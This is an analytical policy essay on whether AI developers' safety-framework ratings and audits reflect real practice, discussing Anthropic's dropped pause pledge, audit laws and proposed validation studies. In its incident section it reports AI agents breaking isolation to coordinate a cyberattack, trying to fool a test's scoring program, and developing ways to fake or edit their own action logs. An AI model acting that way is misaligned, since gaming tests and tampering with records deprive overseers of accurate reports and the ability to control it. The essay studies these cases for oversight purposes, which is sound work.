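A few incidents at one company can't show whether good documents go with fewer failures on average. Suppose a top-rated developer has a 20 percent chance of a serious incident each year if good documents indicate safer practice, and a 40 percent chance if they indicate nothing. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely, and then learned of such an incident, should lower the probability that documents are informative from 50 to 33 percent, which is a real change but far from a refutation. The 20 and 40 percent figures are invented, and the size of the change depends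 on them.

Other developers have had incidents too. In July, the AI platform Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an autonomous cyberattack, and days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter). CNN and The Indian Express later reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins during tests. So the four companies with the best framework grades in the 2026 Index have all had at least one such incident.

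These companies build some of the most capable agents, test them on hacking and admit at least some of their failures, so their incidents don't show that good frameworks cause break-ins. A company with a poor framework and no disclosed incidents might have safer test environments, or it might have weaker models or staff who aren't looking for incidents. A fair comparison would require the number of tests each company ran as well as the number of incidents. For example, a company with four incidents in 40,000 test runs (0.01 percent) would have a better record than a company with one incident in 2,000 (0.05 percent).

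### What an audit would add

Unlike readers of a framework, auditors can examine a company's records, question its staff, and test its systems. The records can show whether staff finished a test before a release and what they did with a bad result. An auditor could have found out, for example, whether Google evaluated its Deep Think update before launch. Staff can explain how the company made a decision and who objected. Auditors can also check that a filter is switched on and then try to get past it.

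An investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack shows how much this access can reveal. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days there reading transcripts and running experiments (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

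The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. InternetUA described the agents as looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the test's scoring program so that they could fool it. Nobody could have learned this from OpenAI's safety framework or from testing the finished model.

METR got this access gradually. OpenAI invited the team for two days, then invited it back twice, once to answer questions about how the data was put together and once to provide a fuller set of transcripts. If METR had published after the first visit, it would have based its conclusions on a less complete record.

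OpenAI also limited METR's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The review excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. METR could therefore describe what the agents did but not judge whether OpenAI had responded well. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and spent roughly $400,000 in credits.

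METR found that the agents researched how to fake, edit or delete the transcripts of their own actions, and that they developed working techniques for faking some of the entries. An auditor who relies on a company's logs may have to check that the audited models couldn't have altered them.

The European Code of Practice comes closest to requiring this kind of access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators should be able to see a model's internal activity and written reasoning, and test the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies are exempt if the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could excuse many companies while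 qualified evaluators are scarce. The duty covers the model and its risks more than the company's conduct, so an evaluator might never learn whether staff had ignored an internal objection.

### Audit laws and the December deadline

California has twice considered mandatory audits but adopted neither proposal. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 included a similar duty for large developers, starting in 2030, but the legislature removed it before passing the act. Under the act, large developers must disclose how they use outside assessors but don't have to hire any.

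New York's amended act has no audit requirement either. Illinois has one, but Congress could override it before it takes effect in 2028.

Some people are trying to create an auditing profession before the law requires it. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop standards for audits and make the case for them. AVERI wants auditors to check a company's claims against non-public information and judge its practices against an outside standard. It distinguishes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited review of particular systems to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. METR's six days at OpenAI were closer to the first level.

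Audits may soon become more common. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies will have to choose an auditor before they know the standards.

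Some outside auditors will have little internal audit work to check. In SaferAI's ratings, Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for internal audit, which means their frameworks described no internal auditors whose work an outsider could check. The ratings are based on documents, so some of the seven may have internal auditors they didn't mention.

A more basic objection is that an audit against a weak document proves little. xAI's current framework lets xAI release a model if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". An auditor could confirm that someone at xAI made this determination, and xAI would pass. A competitor with a strict numerical limit could fail by a fraction of a percentage point, even if its model was much safer. Companies could then learn to write documents that are easy to comply with.

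The objection is right about audits that check only whether a company followed its own rules. An auditor who also applied a common standard, as AVERI proposes, could report that xAI had followed its rule and that the rule was too vague to limit anything. Regulators could also require auditors to list every commitment they found too unclear to check. Even a narrow audit would catch a company that falsely claimed to have run tests.

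An auditor's independence is harder to guarantee. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that is too critical, and if it sets the scope, it can exclude the worst part of its record. Legislators could require auditors to disclose their fees and any limits on what they examined. METR published both for its work at OpenAI, so readers can use them to decide how far to trust its conclusions.

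### A study that could settle the question

The December audits could allow a proper test of validity. SaferAI or another rater would score every company's framework and publish the results before the auditors began, so that nobody could adjust the scores afterwards. Auditors who hadn't seen those scores would then check a fixed list of practices at each company, such as whether staff test models on schedule and who can access the weights. They would also inspect each company's internal incident log, because relying on public disclosures would penalize the more honest companies. After two or three years, researchers could see whether companies with higher scores had better practices and fewer incidents per test.

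The main difficulty is the small number of companies. With twelve developers, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could miss a moderate but useful relationship. Researchers could learn more from the same companies by comparing individual practices. Twenty practices at twelve companies would provide 240 pairs, each with one mark for what the company wrote and another for what the auditor found. Pairs from the same company wouldn't be independent, so they would provide less information than 240 separate observations, but they could show which parts of a document are most reliable. For example, promises about testing schedules might be better evidence of actual practice than promises about security.

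The researchers would also need to compare the document scores with simpler predictors, such as the size of a company's safety staff or its results on Gray Swan's benchmarks. If the number of safety staff predicted audited practice just as well, an investor could use that number instead of the 65 criteria.

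## Does tracking improve conduct or only the documents?

A score can make a company safer even if it measures safety poorly, because a developer embarrassed by a poor grade may run better tests. But the developer could also improve only its documents. The best-documented case is Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its framework then received a higher grade. Law and competition explain the rewrite better than scoring does, though, so the case is stronger evidence that scores can fail to reflect a major change than that companies write their policies to please the scorers.

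### How tracking could change conduct

A tracker compares developers, and those near the bottom look bad to customers, job applicants and officials. Employees who want better safeguards can point to a competitor that has already promised them. SaferAI's peer ceiling is based on the same idea. Once several companies have adopted a practice, legislators can require it of the rest without guessing whether it is feasible.

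When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its own policy, it said it had similarly hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards and their policies inform laws. It thinks this partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months of the first version, and California, New York and the EU later began to require them.

Some of this might have happened anyway. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic credits METR with introducing the general approach and says the policy helps it meet promises it made to the White House and in Seoul. Companies that received the same government requests could have written similar documents without copying one another.

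There is better evidence that a published promise can change conduct. Anthropic's old policy required it to apply safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic says this requirement led it to build increasingly accurate filters for dangerous requests and answers. It activated the safeguards in May 2025, before SB 53 became law, so it apparently did this work because of a voluntary promise.

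Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet that month. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to get around the filters than to steal the model. That is plausible, but Anthropic should expect suspicion because it narrowed the standard just before applying it.

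It is harder to show that outside tracking adds anything to the effect of the promise itself. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". But he was promoting his own project, and answering a survey requires little of a company. xAI and Google DeepMind softened promises in the months after SaferAI first published marks on its 65 criteria, so the prospect of a lower mark evidently didn't stop them.

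### How scoring could make documents worse

A company can improve its score more easily by changing its documents than by changing its conduct. It can add provisions that are easy to keep, replace "we will" with "we will consider", or put its most demanding promises in a document that no law requires it to follow.

Suppose a rater gives 5 percent of the total score to a pledge to stop development, and another 5 percent to each of three criteria about public reporting. A company drops its pledge, and its mark on that criterion falls from 50 to 0. It also describes its reporting more fully, and its marks on the other three rise from 25 to 50. The change in its total is

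(0.05 × −50) + 3 × (0.05 × 25) = −2.5 + 3.75 = +1.25

so the company scores higher after giving up the only promise that could have stopped it. Better reporting takes some staff time, whereas a pause could cost a company its place among the leading developers. Anyone who cared only about the score would make this trade.

There is little public evidence that any developer has rewritten its framework to please a rater. Companies have stronger reasons to rewrite, including legal liability and pressure from competitors, and both were present in Anthropic's case.

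### A legal framework beside a voluntary one

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the new law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. In version 3.0 of that policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms as severe as "existential threats", a much higher threshold than the fifty deaths in California's law. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on those harms and will deal with legal requirements elsewhere.

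Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, objects that this puts the detailed commitments where nobody can enforce them and leaves California with a vague document. Gallagher writes that the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to satisfy.

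The Future of Life Institute's summary of the framework's March 2026 version is more favorable. It describes two tiers for each of four risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and sabotage or loss of control) and mentions required safeguards for the weapons tiers. The legal document covers more kinds of danger than the voluntary policy, which has no thresholds for cyberattacks or manipulation. But the legal document applies mainly to models that Anthropic has released and only to some it uses internally, whereas one of the voluntary policy's main concerns is a model that sabotages research inside the company.

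Anthropic may have a legitimate reason to keep two documents. If California could enforce every sentence of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's lawyers might well have removed the most ambitious ones. SB 53 still covers the voluntary policy in part, because it penalizes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A false claim in one of Anthropic's voluntary reports could probably lead to a penalty.

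OpenAI also has two frameworks, and *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how they fit together. The Preparedness Framework sets out how OpenAI tests a model, chooses safeguards and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The Frontier Governance Framework relates that work to California's act and the European Code, and adds formal model reports, triggers for updating them, and a role for outside experts.

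This arrangement could complicate future disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. A critic who found a breach of the Preparedness Framework might first have to show that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow that document and not only the newer one. Trackers could help by recording which law, if any, makes each provision binding. Simply counting provisions is counterproductive, because a company that restates its existing duties in a second document gets credit for them twice.

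### What changed between versions 2.2 and 3.0

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training if a model needs ASL-3 security that isn't ready | Delay highly capable models only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its competitors all have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them |
| Models that already exist | Replace a released model, or delete stored weights, if no interim safeguard is good enough | No equivalent |
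| AI that automates AI research | Make a case that risks from misaligned models are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Recommend that every developer make a strong safety argument, at a higher threshold |
| Notice to government | Tell a US agency if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | No equivalent |
| Public reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when releasing a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well |
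| Future safeguards | Stricter standards at higher thresholds, mostly undefined | A published roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Outside checks | A review about once a year of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | The same review, plus a public review of the risk analysis in limited cases |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. It mostly gave up commitments about the future, when its models may be more dangerous and the right safeguards may not exist.

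The new Risk Reports could raise a provision count during such a change. Version 3.0 lists sixteen items for a report to cover, twelve of them required every time and four only when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers. A tracker that treats each item as a provision would add sixteen to Anthropic's total and subtract three for the removed clauses on pausing training, replacing a released model and deleting weights. These changes alone would raise the count by thirteen, even though Anthropic had given up its main promise to stop.

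The count for the whole policy might still have fallen, because Anthropic also removed long lists of criteria for its tests and safeguards. Either way, a reader couldn't tell from the total what had happened to the pause.

A presence check could miss the change too. Version 3.0 still contains the words "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only for the two situations in the table. A lenient checker could count that sentence as a yes for halting development. Anthropic has since added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases (version 3.4, July 2026). That may be sincere, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

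### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which each company would be worse off acting alone even if all would benefit from acting together. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

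Anthropic also found that its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results are in.

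Some of the later safeguards may also be impossible for one company to build. In a report on protecting model weights that Anthropic cites, the research organization RAND says its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described pressure under the old rules to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. That pressure is the best argument for the rewrite. A strict promise to stop can do harm if it biases the tests that are supposed to trigger it, and a company that won't have to stop has less reason to ignore evidence that its models are dangerous.

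The rewrite only partly removes that pressure. Anthropic must now get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if its models cross the threshold for automated AI research, and the clauses about delaying depend on the same threshold. Anthropic decides when a model has crossed it, and has revised the definition twice since February. Under the July version, the threshold isn't met if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be while overall progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a reasonable aim, but a narrower definition also postpones the outside review. In April, though, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes, the power to request a review at any time and to approve the reviewers.

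### How firm the old promise was

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the rewritten policy but became more positive on closer reading. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. They also point to a footnote in the old policy under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

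Anthropic's introduction to version 3.0 does not account for this footnote. It says the old commitments applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which makes the old policy sound stricter than it was. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

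That difference matters even if the old promise was never absolute. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception publicly, which would have harmed its reputation somewhat. Williams and Freund also think an actual pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act. Governments are unlikely to react the same way to a Risk Report in which Anthropic describes the danger as unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway.

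Anthropic could have been plainer about what it was giving up. Its announcement discusses the reasons for the rewrite at length but never uses the word "pause". The changelog, which listed changes in detail for earlier versions, calls this one "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement. The policy says more directly that Anthropic cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Karnofsky was more direct still, and said the biggest change in the new version was the move away from implied promises to pause. A tracker that relied on the announcement could have missed this change, much as readers of OpenAI's 2025 changelog could have missed the narrower promise on fine-tuning.

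Gallagher concludes, more harshly, that if the most safety-conscious developer treats the law as an exercise in minimizing its commitments, the rest of the industry will follow. Policy analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for expensive training runs wouldn't accept promises that reduce their returns.

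### Weaker pledges, better grades

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for retreating from pledges to pause, but the four companies' grades for safety frameworks moved in different directions.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Reviewers' finding on the pause pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Rolled back a unilateral pause to "consideration" that depends on competitors |
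| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | May adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Effectively voided earlier commitments |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Backslid |

Two of the four companies got a higher grade in the edition that criticized them for weakening their pledges, and only one got a lower grade.

The evidence of retreat is clearest for Anthropic, where anyone can compare the two texts. OpenAI's retreat is milder, since the company has added an exception to its pledge but hasn't withdrawn it. Its Preparedness Framework still calls for a halt to development at the highest capability level. The framework dates from April 2025, so OpenAI's retreat came before both editions of the Index. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the finding rests on the panel's judgement, and the report doesn't quote the sentences that changed.

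Google DeepMind and Meta both published new versions in April 2026, less than two months after Anthropic's rewrite. This fits Williams and Freund's worry, expressed in March, that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to lower their own commitments without adding comparable transparency. However, Google had said in an earlier framework that it might not follow its own protocols unless others adopted similar ones, and OpenAI's exception predates Anthropic's rewrite by ten months. Competition affects all four companies and explains the pattern at least as well as imitation does.

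Their recent statements about pausing have the same weakness. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, each statement is conditional on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to pause first or specified what would trigger or end a pause.

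The provisions the reviewers praised don't fully explain Anthropic's better grade. Version 2.2 already included an executive responsible for the policy and an outside check on procedures, so these can't account for an improvement. The external review of Risk Reports was a real addition, although Anthropic is required to get one only in narrow circumstances or when the Trust asks.

The panel also had a second document to read, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers harms of more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Those figures closely match the ones in SB 53. A reviewer looking for a numerical risk limit might have credited Anthropic with one, although the company had mostly repeated the law. The confidential grades don't show whether any reviewer did.

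Anthropic's average may also have risen by only 0.01 points, or by almost 0.7, if the institute rounds these averages down as it seems to do with overall scores.

The institute did notice the change. Its first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the company's "walk-back on pause commitments". But a customer or official who saw only the letter grade would have concluded that Anthropic's framework had become stronger. The institute could prevent this by grading the commitment to stop separately and showing that grade next to the average.

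### When revising a promise is reasonable

Developers are sometimes right to break or rewrite a commitment. The first version of Anthropic's policy required a full round of tests every three months, among other triggers. Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test often rather than well, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. A tracker that counted every loosened requirement as a step backward would have marked Anthropic down for a change that may have improved its tests.

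Williams and Freund defend the 2026 rewrite on similar grounds. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency, which they think was the best option.

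Williams and Freund are probably right that an honest weak promise is better than a strong one the company doesn't intend to keep. But Anthropic had other options. It could have promised to stop if it failed to maintain the ASL-3 protections it already had, which would have required no new technology or cooperation from competitors. Williams and Freund note that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause even in that case. They also suggest other promises Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. The collective action problem explains why Anthropic wouldn't promise to meet the highest security standard, but not why so few unconditional stopping points remain.

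Transparency has improved, though. Samadi argues that a framework is valuable because it lets outsiders ask which test and assessment supported a release and who approved it. The Risk Reports provide more of this information than the old summaries did, and Williams and Freund say no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic still chooses its own goals, grades its own progress and makes most redaction decisions.

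Trackers can separate learning from retreat by comparing what each version requires in the same situation. When Anthropic changed the testing interval from three months to six, it still had to test. But if a model crosses a danger threshold before adequate safeguards exist, while competitors are being careless, the two versions differ. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to hold back or publicly invoke its exception. Version 3.0 lets it go ahead if it explains why and, where the comparison with competitors is a major reason, gets the approval of its board and the Trust. This is a weaker commitment, even if Anthropic was right to make the change.

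### Separating tracking from law and competition

The dates of recent revisions suggest that law has influenced these documents more than scores have. Anthropic's compliance framework and an update of xAI's framework both appeared in the last weeks before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute observed that five developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Competition better explains the weaker pause pledges, since Anthropic itself gives that reason.

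Researchers could see the effect of competition more easily by comparing developers that are close to their own thresholds with developers that are further away. If competition drives the retreat, a company should weaken a pledge when one of its models is about to trigger it, while companies with less capable models keep theirs unchanged. If companies are just copying Anthropic, those with less capable models should weaken theirs too.

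An experiment could isolate the effect of tracking. Companies have already seen their marks on SaferAI's criteria, so a rater could draw up 65 new ones and score twelve companies on each, producing 780 marks. The rater would publish a random half of the marks and keep the rest secret for a year. New laws and new competitors would affect both halves equally, so any difference between them would come from publishing the marks.

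Suppose that companies improved their text on 15 percent of the published criteria and 10 percent of the secret ones. Treating the marks as independent, the standard error of the five-point difference would be

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 390 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 390) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points, so the experiment could just about detect an effect of that size. It might understate the effect, because a company that improves one provision after a bad mark may improve a related one at the same time.

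Better text would still not show better conduct. Auditors would have to check the practices themselves at the start and end of the year, such as when staff ran tests and whether a failed test delayed a release. They would have to do this without knowing which marks the rater had published. If the half with published marks improved on paper but not in the auditors' findings, tracking would have changed only the documents.
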